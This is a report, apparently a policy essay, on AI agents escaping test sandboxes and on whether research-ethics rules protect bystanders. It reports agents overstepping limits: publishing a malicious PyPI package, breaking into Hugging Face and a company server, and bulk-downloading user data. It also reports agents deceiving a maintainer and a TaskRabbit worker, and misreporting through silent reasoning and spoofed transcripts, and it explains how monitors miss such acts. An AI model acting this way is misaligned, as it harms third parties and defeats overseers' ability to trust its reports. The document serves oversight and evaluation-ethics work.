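Whether a delay is short or long depends on how quickly an agent can do harm. Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI for less than an hour, and 15 systems ran it. Even if a person had been alerted when the package went up, a response time of an hour, the same as AISI's, would have been too slow to protect those systems.

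The measured delay also depends on the starting point. OpenAI recognised its agents' role at Hugging Face on 20 July, 23 days after the June alert about the same evaluation and nine days after the break-in. A tester that publishes only the delay can choose the starting point that makes it look shortest, so it should publish the dates of the first crossing, the first alert and when someone understood what the alert meant.

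These delays exclude crossings that nobody has noticed yet, so their average is probably too short. Anthropic's average rose when it found the January incident, although its monitoring had not become slower.

### The agent's own record

Most of these measures depend on transcripts, which record an agent's actions, their results and often the agent's written reasoning. Transcripts are indispensable, but they are not a complete or neutral account of what happened.

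AISI tested models for cheating, which it defines as out-of-scope action, and found that every model attempted it. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their reasoning. A monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of bad intent will miss any case where the agent wrote nothing about it.

Asking the agent afterwards doesn't solve this, because its answer can depend on how the question is worded. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to enter the real company's system, the model said yes 75 per cent of the time. When researchers then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real production system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

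Transcripts can also be false. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Spoofing at that rate could easily hide the few crossings a tester is looking for.

Testers need a second log that the agent cannot write to, such as network traffic recorded outside the sandbox, to compare with the agent's transcript. If the transcript contains 200 outside requests and the network log contains 230, testers have to explain the 30 missing from the transcript. The log should be kept on a separate system. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the package server they were using, so a log stored there would have been hard to trust.

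The network log may also show that an agent contacted GitHub but not what it posted, since most web traffic is encrypted. Outsiders sometimes have the missing information. According to an SC Media commentary on testing contracts, Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion. That record was independent of both OpenAI and the agents.

### Can old runs be audited?

Testers often learn about a fault long after the runs it affected. They then need to know which runs used the faulty configuration and what the agents did in them.

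The SC Media column recommends keeping a dated record of every run. The record would list the version of the environment, the network rules in force, the permitted targets, the model and safeguards used, whether customers shared the environment, and where the evidence is stored. A tester that discovers a fault could then look up the affected runs instead of having staff reconstruct the history by hand, possibly after some logs have expired.

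Anthropic's experience supports this. It had kept transcripts from January, so it could still investigate in August. But it relied on an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed some. With an accurate record of each run's network access, Anthropic could have selected the exposed runs directly and counted them to get the missing denominator for its crossing rate.

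The record has to show the actual settings, though. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the environments were sealed, so a form filled in from the specification would have repeated the mistake for every run. Running a connection check and automatically saving its result would have been much more reliable.

A tester can measure auditability by picking 100 old runs at random and asking a team that did not conduct them to establish which model took part, what it could access and what it did. If the team succeeds for 80, the tester can expect to be unable to account for about a fifth of its past runs when the next fault is discovered.

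### When the evidence expires

A containment result is specific to the model, environment and task tested. Anthropic's simulations show how much the result can change when one of these changes. In one scenario, a hacking exercise had no solution within its stated scope. In another, agents could not finish ordinary coding work without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary. The third was a simplified version of the situation that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

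| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary in coding work | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic warns against taking the exact rates literally, partly because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but the differences between scenarios are still useful. Testing Mythos 5 only on the Hugging Face scenario would have revealed no attacks. Sonnet 4.6 looks safer than Mythos 5.1 in the hacking exercise but far more dangerous in the coding work.

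Newer models are not always safer. Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22 per cent of the hacking exercises, and its successor, Opus 4.8, did so in 39 per cent. In September, AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra attempted more unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models.

A small change to the environment can matter as much as a new model. When Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from points in its original run, the model acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of attempts. The share fell to about 23 per cent when researchers added a notice to the company's system that access was not permitted, and to zero with a forceful instruction from the operator. A rate measured with that instruction in place might not hold if someone later shortened the prompt.

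Evidence that a machine has no physical connection to any network still holds when the model is replaced, because replacing the model does not create a connection. Evidence about software barriers is less durable, because a more capable model may find a flaw that earlier ones missed, as OpenAI's agents did with the package proxy. Evidence about an agent's restraint is the least durable. If an agent left an open connection unused in 30,000 runs, the tester would still have to start counting again with the next model.

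The result of a containment test can also depend on how much computing the agent is allowed to use. AISI has found that raising this limit changes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can solve. A higher limit also gives the agent more time to look for a way around an obstacle, so the same model may need retesting in the same sandbox when the limit is raised.

### What testers publish

AISI and Anthropic have published how many runs they reviewed, how many had known crossings, and many of the relevant dates. AISI gives separate run totals for the two models that crossed the boundary, so readers can calculate a crossing rate for each. Anthropic has released one full transcript and reported how several of its monitors performed on its own incidents. This is more than outsiders usually learn about a company's security failures.

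Most of the figures needed to interpret those counts are missing. Anthropic has not reported how many of the 141,006 runs were connected or how many misconfigured sandboxes it found in August. It says its new blocking monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in its incidents, but it gives no catch rate and built the monitors after the incidents. AISI's incident report does not estimate how many crossings its search might have missed. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot assess the overall effectiveness of OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitoring from what the companies have made public.

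Ranking testers by their number of known crossings would be unfair until they publish these figures. Anthropic's total rose from three incidents to four because the company found transcripts its first search had missed. A tester that had never searched its old runs would still report none.

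## Do the rules on human-subject research protect third parties?

The rules on human-subject research would have protected few of the third parties in the 2026 incidents. In the United States, these rules cover the people a researcher studies, and AI testers usually study only the model. The rules also apply mainly to research that the federal government conducts or funds, which excludes most of the tests that AI companies run. They are more useful when testers plan for an agent to contact strangers, because someone else can then review the plan.

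### The Belmont principles

In 1974 the US Congress created a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. Its members had some notorious abuses to consider. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, for example, researchers left disadvantaged Black men untreated long after an effective treatment became available. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces in *Read the Belmont Report*, rests on three principles:

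- **Respect for persons:** researchers should let people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protect those who cannot decide. This is the basis of informed consent.
- **Beneficence:** researchers should avoid doing harm, and should make the likely benefits as large and the likely harms as small as they can.
- **Justice:** the benefits and burdens of research should fall fairly. Researchers should not pick people merely because they are easy to reach or manipulate.

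Justice is relevant to AI tests because agents with live access tend to contact whoever is easy to find. Open-source maintainers work in public and accept proposals from strangers, so they are likely to receive more than their share of these contacts.

The commission allowed researchers to withhold information from subjects only if the study required it, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and the researchers had a plan to debrief subjects afterwards where appropriate. Researchers could not withhold information just because disclosing it would be inconvenient.

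### What the Common Rule requires

The Common Rule turned these principles into US regulations. HHS and fifteen other federal departments and agencies issued the current version, which took effect in July 2018, according to HHS's *Revised Common Rule*.

The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and the definition explicitly includes testing and evaluation. Under section 46.102, as given in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does one of two things:

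- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses it; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Interaction includes communication, and intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for research. Private information includes anything a person has provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay private, such as a medical record.

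Unless an exemption applies, a review board must approve the research before it starts. The board, called an institutional review board in the US, has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. Section 46.111 requires the board to find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the selection of subjects is fair. The board also checks the arrangements for consent, safety monitoring and privacy.

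When the board weighs a study's benefits against its risks, it counts the importance of the knowledge, which may help everybody, but the criteria mention only risks to subjects. A board can therefore approve a study because it would help the public without having to consider how the study might harm the public. The rule does mention people outside the study when it requires prompt reports of unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others", but these reports come after the problem has occurred.

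Section 46.116 lets a board waive consent if all of these conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use information without identities.
- The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
- The researchers will give subjects further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

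Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.

### Who has to follow it

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A university team with a federal grant has to follow it, but a company testing its own model with its own money normally does not. The rule would therefore not have covered the tests by Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier unless a federal agency had supported or regulated them. The same condition would apply to the test by AISI, which is part of the UK government.

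It is harder to say whether the rule covers US government testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce, which has adopted the rule. However, the rule does not count authorised operational activities in support of national security missions as research, and each agency decides which of its activities qualify. An agency could probably put some of its hacking tests in that category.

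### Was the maintainer a human subject?

If a US university had run AISI's July test with a federal grant, the rule would have applied. The answers to four questions would then determine whether the maintainer the agent tried to deceive was a human subject.

1. **Was the test research?** Probably. It compared two cyber ranges, and other evaluators could use the results. A test that a company ran only to decide whether to release one product would be less clearly research.
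2. **Was he a living individual?** Yes.
3. **Did a researcher interact with him?** The agent sent the messages, and an agent is not a researcher. But someone who sends out a survey with an automatic mailing program is still communicating with the people who receive it. It would be strange if a more capable program removed the researcher's responsibility. The better objection is that nobody running the test meant to contact him.
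4. **Did the researchers obtain and use information about him?** This is the difficult question.

On a narrow reading of the rules, the maintainer was not a research subject, because the testers wanted to know whether an agent could solve a challenge and his reply had nothing to do with that. On a broad reading, he was a subject, because the test recorded how he responded to pressure from invented people and the testers then studied his response. AISI cited his refusal as one of the factors that limited the damage.

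| | Narrow reading: information about the model only | Broad reading: information about him as well |
|---|---|---|
| Is he a human subject? | No | Yes |
| Must a board approve the test? | Not on his account | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Must he consent? | No | Yes, unless the board waives consent |
| Must the testers explain the test to him afterwards? | No | Whenever appropriate, if the board waived consent |

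The narrow reading fits the wording better. AISI examined his response in order to investigate an incident, not to study him. A board would probably agree, since the Minnesota board described below decided that a study that deliberately contacted maintainers was not human-subject research.

Even the broad reading would have helped him very little, because he would have become a subject partway through a run, when consent was no longer possible. The rule requires approval if researchers who had not planned to involve people later propose to do so, but an agent can involve someone without any researcher proposing it.

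If the testers had planned the deception, a board applying the broad reading would have had good grounds to refuse, because the rule forbids unnecessary risk to subjects and the testers didn't need to involve the maintainer to study whether an agent solves a cyber range. But the minimal-risk condition might not have stopped them. Maintainers of popular projects already receive bad code and dishonest messages, so a board could decide that one more attempt was an ordinary part of this maintainer's day. The more often agents harass maintainers, then, the easier it becomes to call further harassment minimal. The board also wouldn't have to count the risk to everyone who might install the malicious code, because the test gathered no information about them.

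The definition can give testers a reason to learn less about the people their agents affect. Testers may need approval only if they study a stranger's replies, though the stranger goes through the same thing either way.

### What if an agent enters a company's server?

Under the Common Rule, a human subject must be a living individual, so a company cannot be one. The rule gives a company no protection if an agent breaks into its server, reads its business records and uses up a week of its engineers' time.

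The people whose records are on the server have a better claim to being human subjects. The second half of the definition doesn't require contact with them, and it may be met if a researcher obtains identifiable private information about them. When Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk, those users might have qualified as human subjects if the rule had applied to Anthropic and the data identified them.

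A narrow reading could again exclude these users, because their data reached an agent's sandbox without any researcher wanting it. That argument is weaker once the tester stores the data in transcripts that its staff read. Oddly, users whom nobody contacted may then have a stronger claim to be subjects than a maintainer whom an agent repeatedly tried to deceive.

Even if the users had counted as research subjects, they would have had little practical protection before the break-in. The testers did not know which server the agent would enter, so they could not have asked the users for consent. A review board could not have waived consent either, because nobody had proposed an intrusion.

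### When testers plan to contact people

The definition is easier to apply when a test measures how a person reacts. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, tested the model for dangerous abilities. One was getting people to complete simple tasks through TaskRabbit, a site for hiring workers.

According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not admit this and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

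The worker was probably a human subject under the Common Rule. The testers wanted to know whether the model could get a person to help, and they could learn this only from what the worker did. The harm appears to have been slight, but the testers could easily have hired adults who agreed in advance to be misled about the study. The rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments done on those terms. However, workers who expect a trick may be more suspicious.

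The people who received the AI Village emails described earlier were more like research subjects than AISI's maintainer was, because their reactions were part of what the project measured. But without federal support, the rule would not have bound Sage, which runs the project.

#### The Linux patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel to see whether reviewers would catch them. *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Machek, 2021) quotes an investigation by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which found that the researchers had used false identities. The case closely resembles AISI's incident, except that the Minnesota researchers meant to deceive the maintainers.

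The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the resulting paper. The paper's four reviewers put it in the top 5 per cent of submissions. IEEE S&P (2021) later acknowledged that one reviewer had briefly raised a possible ethical concern, which the others did not discuss. After people objected to the experiment online in November 2020, the conference asked the researchers to consult their university's review board. The board decided the study was not human-subject research and so was outside its jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper.

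A separate project by the same group revived the controversy in April 2021. The conference's programme committee then read the documents sent to the review board and found that they did not describe the experiment in enough detail. It concluded that asking for a ruling after the experiment had been a mistake. Committee members still disagreed about whether the maintainers were human subjects, but they had "no doubt" that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected. They also criticised the researchers for not explaining the study to the maintainers afterwards.

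The committee thought the researchers could have learned as much or more from a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project, with far less risk. They learned very little from the real one. Three of the patches were flawed, and the maintainers rejected all three, though not necessarily because they had noticed the planted bugs. The committee found that these results did not convincingly support the paper's main claims.

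The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it. By then, the kernel's developers had taken on a lot of extra work. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, had asked them to stop accepting the university's patches and re-examine its earlier contributions, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches into kernel*. The developers found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux.

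In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university apologised for the "extra work". Most of that work came after the rejected patches, when the developers could no longer trust the university's other contributions. An ethics board considering only the time needed to review a few patches would have badly underestimated the burden.

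#### The Reddit experiment

In April 2025, the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, disclosed that researchers at the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its members. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without saying that an AI wrote them. In some, the accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess personal details about the member being answered, such as age and political views, from that member's earlier posts.

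These members would have been human subjects under the US definition, because the researchers were measuring whether the comments changed their minds. The exemption for harmless experiments would not have applied, because nobody had agreed in advance to be misled. The researchers would have needed a waiver of consent, and a board might well have decided that telling a fabricated story of rape to people who thought they were talking to a survivor posed more than minimal risk.

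The Swiss university's ethics committee had examined the project and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. The advice was not binding. After the disclosure, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

The Minnesota board ruled after the experiment and with too little information. The Zurich committee saw the problem beforehand but could not make the researchers follow its advice. Extending human-subject rules to AI tests would therefore help only if boards received full plans before testing began and could reject them.

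### The Menlo Report

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted the Belmont principles to research on computers and networks. It kept all three principles and added a fourth, respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for results.

Their most important change for third parties is to apply the principles when research has "human-harming potential", whether or not the people at risk are its subjects. They include victims of computer crime among the people who may be affected without being subjects, and they also consider companies and network owners. The maintainer, the people who rely on his software and the company with the server would therefore all count, without anyone first having to settle whether a test gathered information about them.

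Dittrich and Kenneally also argue for a broader reading of the Common Rule, in which an intervention could include changing how someone's computer works. On that reading, a person might become a subject if a test agent's malicious package ran on their laptop and sent back a password. Dittrich and Kenneally believe the rule was meant to protect people research might harm, although its definition of a subject focuses on people researchers study.

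They want researchers to identify, before a study begins, everyone it might affect, prepare for unlikely but severe outcomes, and list the people to notify if something goes wrong. If researchers cannot reach every affected person, they can notify a service provider that can help, as AISI did with GitHub.

The report does not require researchers to eliminate all risk. One of its examples is a researcher studying live malicious software, which might infect outside computers despite several layers of protection. A board should compare that risk with the problems people already encounter online, and weigh it against the value of understanding the software. The same reasoning could permit a carefully contained AI test with a small chance of escape. AISI's open connection would be much harder to defend this way, because few layers of protection separated the agent from the public.

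The report has no enforcement mechanism. EPIC (2012), a privacy group, criticised the draft because non-binding principles give individuals few rights, and urged the Department of Homeland Security to follow federal privacy laws instead. A notice in the Federal Register (2012) clarified, in response to public comments, that the report was mainly for academic and private-sector researchers, not the department's employees. Today's AI companies are therefore part of its intended audience, but they are not required to follow it.

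Protecting third parties depends on researchers foreseeing whom their work might affect. A team studying a known piece of malicious software can often predict which computers it might infect. An agent on the open internet can choose its own targets, so a list of everyone it might affect could be too broad to be useful. Testers can still list the services an agent is most likely to use, such as GitHub and PyPI, and arrange an emergency contact at each.

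### What security conferences ask

Conferences can enforce some of these principles by refusing to publish papers that violate them. After the Minnesota case, IEEE S&P announced changes for its 2022 conference. Authors would declare whether their work involved human subjects, and any reviewer could flag an ethical concern. A standing ethics committee would examine every flagged paper, even if a review board had already approved the study, and could reject it regardless of its technical merit.

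In later calls for papers, the symposium has asked researchers whose work could cause harm to explain how they treated participants and other people the experiment might have affected. The USENIX Security Symposium, another leading conference, has required submissions to include an ethics discussion since 2025.

This gives university researchers a reason to think about third parties, because their careers depend on publishing. It has less effect on AI companies, which release most of their test results on their own websites. A conference also sees a paper only after the experiment, so it can discourage other teams from running similar experiments but cannot stop an agent that is already sending messages.

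### Where the rules could be extended

Federal agencies could extend the Common Rule without rewriting it. The head of an agency may apply some or all of the rule's requirements to research that the agency conducts, supports or regulates but that the rule would not otherwise cover. An agency that funds AI evaluations could therefore require a review board to approve any test in which an AI agent can message strangers or reach their systems. The board would examine the planned access instead of trying to decide in advance whether each possible victim was a human subject. A company without federal money could choose to require the same approval.

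The boards would need different expertise. Dittrich and Kenneally warned that many boards knew too little about computing to recognise a risky study and might wrongly exempt it. The Common Rule lets a board consult outside specialists, but they cannot vote. An AI evaluator's board should have at least one voting member who can tell whether a sandbox is really closed.

Boards might also struggle to keep up with changes to AI tests. The Common Rule generally requires them to review higher-risk research at least once a year and to approve changes before researchers make them, but AI testers may change the model, the prompt or the network settings several times in a week. Requiring a full meeting for each change would delay a lot of harmless work, but if boards reviewed no changes, the test could soon differ from the one they approved. Boards would do better to approve a range of models, tasks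 and connections in advance, and require a new decision only when testers want to go outside it.

A board can't obtain consent from people nobody expected the agent to reach, but before the test it can ask what the agent could reach, who is watching it, and how the testers would find and notify anyone it affected. Asking those questions might have led AISI to notice the gap in its monitoring before the July test.

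## What does research ethics say about risk to bystanders?

Research ethicists generally hold that bystanders, the people a study puts at risk who are not its subjects, are owed some protection. They disagree about how much risk a study may impose on bystanders and who should decide. Almost all their cases come from medicine, so their standards need to be adapted for an AI agent that picks its own targets.

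### Risk from the work itself

Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University, came to the subject through gene therapy, which often uses modified viruses that a patient can shed and pass on to other people. He wondered whether research policies addressed this. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the record of a workshop run by the US Office for Human Research Protections, gives his definition of bystander risk. It covers harm to "identifiable individuals or groups of individuals" that follows directly from the research activities, but not harm from the knowledge they produce.

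Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, separates "process-related" from "outcome-related" risks. The untreated men in the Tuskegee syphilis study, for example, could infect their sexual partners whatever the researchers found out, so that risk was process-related. Live access creates process-related risks too. The risk that a criminal learns something useful from a published test result is outcome-related and a separate problem.

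Bystanders can be at risk even when a study involves no physical danger. One speaker at OHRP's workshop described a professor who wanted to see how managers respond to complaints. The professor wrote to 200 top restaurants in a major city, falsely claiming that a diner had suffered severe food poisoning. Chefs and waiters could have lost their jobs. An AI agent that sends false messages to strangers exposes them to similar harm.

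The word "identifiable" in Kimmelman's definition is ambiguous. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told the workshop that researchers should consider only identifiable bystanders, because planning for everyone else starts to resemble public policy. But he also gave the example of a patient who drives home still affected by an anaesthetic and kills a stranger, whom nobody could have named beforehand. If "identifiable" means that the researcher must know the person's name, the definition leaves out nearly everyone an AI agent might harm. The definition works better if a description is enough, such as "maintainers of popular open-source projects".

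### The Zika trials

In 2016, during a Zika virus epidemic, US researchers proposed a human challenge trial, in which they would vaccinate healthy volunteers and then deliberately infect them. Zika usually causes mild symptoms in adults but is far more dangerous in pregnancy. *NIH Ethics Panel Vetoes Zika Human Infection Trials* reports that about 10 per cent of pregnant women with confirmed infections in the United States that year had a baby with severe birth defects.

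An infected volunteer could pass the virus to a sexual partner, mainly through semen, and if the partner was pregnant it could reach the fetus. Mosquitoes could also carry it to strangers. UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* adds that the virus might have spread by other routes nobody knew about.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had agreed to fund a Zika virus human challenge trial. Together with an army research institute, it asked an independent panel, chaired by the lawyer and bioethicist Seema Shah, whether such a trial would be ethical. *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman et al., 2017) gives the panel's answer.

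The panel thought the risks to volunteers were acceptable if they consented and the researchers took precautions, such as confining them. But bystanders might not know about the risk, be able to avoid it or have any chance to refuse it, so the panel wanted the risk to them to be near zero, as it usually had been in earlier challenge trials. The researchers couldn't promise that because nobody knew how long an infected person could transmit the virus, so they couldn't say when a volunteer could safely go home.

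The panel also doubted that the trial would be useful enough. The vaccines' sponsors did not plan to wait for its results. Cohen (2018), in *As massive Zika vaccine trial struggles, researchers revive plan to intentionally infect*, reports that the panel was confident ordinary field trials could test the leading vaccines, and that it called a challenge trial "premature". Panel members writing for The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, said they did not object to such trials in principle.

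Anna Durbin, who led the proposed study, thought transmission to bystanders was uncommon. In *Researcher*, an interview in IRB Advisor, she pointed out that more than 40,000 travel-related cases had led to only about 40 cases of sexual transmission, or one in a thousand. At that rate, in a trial with 100 volunteers, there would be about a one in ten chance that a volunteer would infect a partner. If one partner in 20 were pregnant, the chance of a baby with birth defects would be about 1 in 2,000.

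That estimate is probably too low, because people with mild symptoms often don't see a doctor and the official count probably missed many infected partners. If it caught only one in 20, the chance of a baby with birth defects rises to 1 in 100. Durbin herself said that the data on infectious virus were poor, because the usual test detects pieces of the virus without showing whether they can infect anyone. The panel therefore had good reason not to rely on the low estimate.

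The panel was too optimistic about field trials, though. By 2018 natural infections had fallen so far that a large vaccine trial was struggling, and researchers revived the challenge plan. Durbin called the panel's report "a great setback". The fall in cases also made a vaccine less urgent, so the delay probably did less harm than it would have during the epidemic.

Durbin's team later exposed 20 women to the virus, according to Freethink's *Why 20 women were just deliberately exposed to Zika*. Starting with women avoided transmission through semen, the route that had worried the panel most. The team then planned a study in men to measure how long the virus stays infectious in semen, which is close to what the panel had needed to know.

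The "near zero" standard has not become a general rule. In 2020 Shah and other ethicists proposed a looser standard for coronavirus challenge trials, and OHRP quotes it. Under their standard, researchers should minimise the risks to third parties and keep them below an upper limit, and the risks should be reasonable given the social value of the research.

To compare the standards, suppose an evaluator plans a thousand runs of a hacking test with reduced safeguards and open internet access. At the overall rate in AISI's July test, an agent would cross the boundary in about 80 runs. Many of those crossings might do little damage, but others could be break-ins or attempts to deceive someone.

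### Does a bystander have to agree?

The argument for consent runs as follows:

1. People have a right to refuse risks that they would bear for the benefit of others.
2. Researchers respect this right by asking their subjects for consent.
3. Bystanders have as strong a right to refuse as subjects do.
4. Researchers should therefore ask bystanders for consent whenever they can.

*Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that US rules set no specific limit on the risk to people outside a study and don't require anyone to ask for their consent.

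Walen (2020), in *Using, Risking, and Consent*, gives a reason to reject the third premise. Using people in a risky way normally requires their permission. A trial uses its subjects to get its results, but it puts bystanders at risk only as a side effect. Walen concludes that researchers can more often do without a bystander's consent than without a subject's, even when the risk is substantial. Frowe (2019), in *Bystanders, risks, and consent*, similarly argues that exposing someone to a significant risk of serious harm does not always require their consent. Both papers belong to a symposium introduced by Eyal and Holtzman (2020) in *Symposium on risks to bystanders in clinical research*.

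The argument fits the Zika trial well, because the trial would have worked equally well if none of the volunteers had partners. It fits an AI test less well. AISI did not need the software maintainer for its research, but its agent was using him, since its plan depended on getting him to approve the code. AISI had given the agent a goal and left it to find the means, much as a company might tell its sales staff to win a contract by any method. That company couldn't dismiss harm to customers its staff defrauded as a side effect.

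Walen's reasoning is more convincing when applied to people who suffer from an agent's activity but play no part in its plan, such as the new developers who could not join RubyGems while it was closed.

Whoever is right about this, consent can't justify the thousand runs, because the evaluator can't ask bystanders it cannot identify. It could ask the owner of a particular network, but a test confined to that network would not need the open internet.

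Telling people about a risk may not protect them. In some HIV studies, participants stop taking their medicine so that researchers can see whether the virus returns. *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* explains that participants' sexual partners normally don't learn about the risk. But attendees at OHRP's workshop heard of two cases in which a participant infected a regular partner whom the researchers had already counselled. A notice on GitHub saying that some strangers may be test agents would probably protect people even less, since readers couldn't tell which strangers were agents.

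### A ceiling for each person

If researchers can't ask bystanders for consent, they can at least limit the risk each one faces. Fernandez Lynch (2020), in *Minimal or reasonable?*, considers where the limit should be. One answer is to allow no more than minimal risk, because a bystander who cannot consent is in much the same position as a subject whose consent has been waived. As described earlier, a review board may waive a subject's consent only if the study poses no more than minimal risk. At OHRP's workshop, she pointed out that the Zika panel's standard gave bystanders more protection than subjects get when a board waives their consent.

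Hausman thinks bystanders need stricter protection than subjects, because bystanders face an unknown risk they can't escape and get nothing in return. He disagrees with Fernandez Lynch less than it seems, because he compares bystanders with subjects who agreed to take part, while she compares them with subjects who were never asked.

Shah told the workshop that researchers should be especially careful about adding unfamiliar risks, because people don't know how to guard against them. Someone who has never been anywhere with Zika won't take precautions against it. By the same reasoning, a software maintainer is familiar with the risk of spam but may not be familiar with the risk of several invented people vouching for malicious code.

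A ceiling on each person's risk can also make an agent look safer when it has more potential victims, a flaw that matters more for AI tests than for most medical trials. Suppose each of the 80 crossings affects one person and ten million people are within the agents' reach. The average risk is then 1 in 125,000, which would satisfy almost any ceiling even though the evaluator expects its agents to affect 80 people.

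Some people face a much higher risk if the agents favour certain targets. If all 80 crossings fall on the maintainers of 2,000 widely used projects, with one maintainer per project, each maintainer faces a risk of 1 in 25. An evaluator should therefore apply the ceiling to the group its agents are most likely to approach. Other evaluators' tests also add to each person's risk. Even at the average risk of 1 in 125,000, fifty similar programmes would together expose each person to a risk of 1 in 2,500, though each programme alone would meet a ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

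### How much good must the test do?

Frowe argues that the permissible risk to bystanders should rise with the expected gains, and she objects to any low ceiling that ignores what a trial might achieve. Her argument depends on two premises: that people may impose some risk on others for a large enough good, and that research can produce goods of that size. Most people accept the first premise in the case of ambulances, which endanger other road users on the way to a patient.

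Refusing a study can also move the risk to other people. Jonathan Herington, a philosopher who spoke at OHRP's workshop, observed that cancelling a challenge trial may leave people with the disease worse off. Similarly, a developer that abandons a test may expose its future customers to a danger the test would have revealed.

These are good reasons not to demand zero risk. But the gains must be real, and they often depend on what other people do. A Zika challenge trial would have achieved little if the vaccines' sponsors had gone ahead without waiting for the results. An AI test would likewise achieve little if its result would not change anyone's decision.

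Proportion also applies to the size of a test. AISI saw 10 crossings in 122 runs. At the same rate, a thousand runs would produce about 82 crossings and narrow the 95 per cent interval for the crossing rate to about a third of its width, between 6.7 and 10.1 per cent. Each extra run adds about the same risk to bystanders, but the evaluator learns less from it than from the one before. The value of what the evaluator learns may therefore justify the first hundred runs but not the last hundred.

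Risks and benefits are hard to put into the same units. Farquhar (2017) describes a US government evaluation of experiments on dangerous influenza viruses that estimated the risks in numbers but could only describe the benefits in words. AI testers have a similar problem. They can estimate a crossing rate, but there is no obvious way to put a number on understanding the model better. If the people weighing the two also want the test to go ahead, they will be tempted to decide that the unquantified benefits outweigh the estimated risks.

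### Who carries the burden?

A study can do more good than harm overall and still treat some people unfairly. Suppose a thousand people each gain a little from a test and one person loses a week's work. Even if the combined gains outweigh the loss, that person can fairly complain if nobody offers to compensate them.

Among OHRP's speakers, Kimmelman argued that the burdens of research should not fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups, and Herington added that bystanders differ in how well they can protect themselves. Both points matter for the thousand runs, because an agent looking for a way into a system will usually get furthest where the defences are weakest. A small charity with one part-time administrator is likely to suffer more than a bank.

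The benefits are also uneven. In the HIV studies, a participant has at least some chance of benefiting from the treatment, while the participant's partner has none. Likewise, when a test agent enters someone's system, the owner may gain nothing except the knowledge that the system had a vulnerability.

Compensation would correct part of this, and it need not be expensive. If each of the 80 crossings costs somebody $1,000 in lost time, full repayment comes to $80,000, or $80 per run. An evaluator that can afford a thousand long runs can probably afford that, but finding the people to repay would be difficult.

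Compensating bystanders afterwards doesn't make it acceptable to harm them, especially when money can't repair the harm, as when someone's private messages are copied.

### Who can agree on everyone's behalf?

Since bystanders can't each give consent, some body could decide for them. In 2006 Resnik and his colleague Richard Sharp argued that review boards should do it, because researchers have a general duty to avoid causing harm. Hausman replied with four objections:

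- Protecting bystanders requires general policies, and boards have no way to make policy or coordinate their decisions.
- Research without human subjects also endangers bystanders, but boards don't review it.
- A board that looks after both groups may protect its subjects less well.
- Bystanders and subjects need different standards, and a board would be likely to apply the same one to both.

The third objection hardly applies to AI tests, most of which have no human subjects to neglect. The second applies with full force.

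Hausman also argues that people at risk should have some say in the decision, and that a committee of experts attached to one institution does not represent them. He concludes that only representative institutions can legitimately set policy on these risks.

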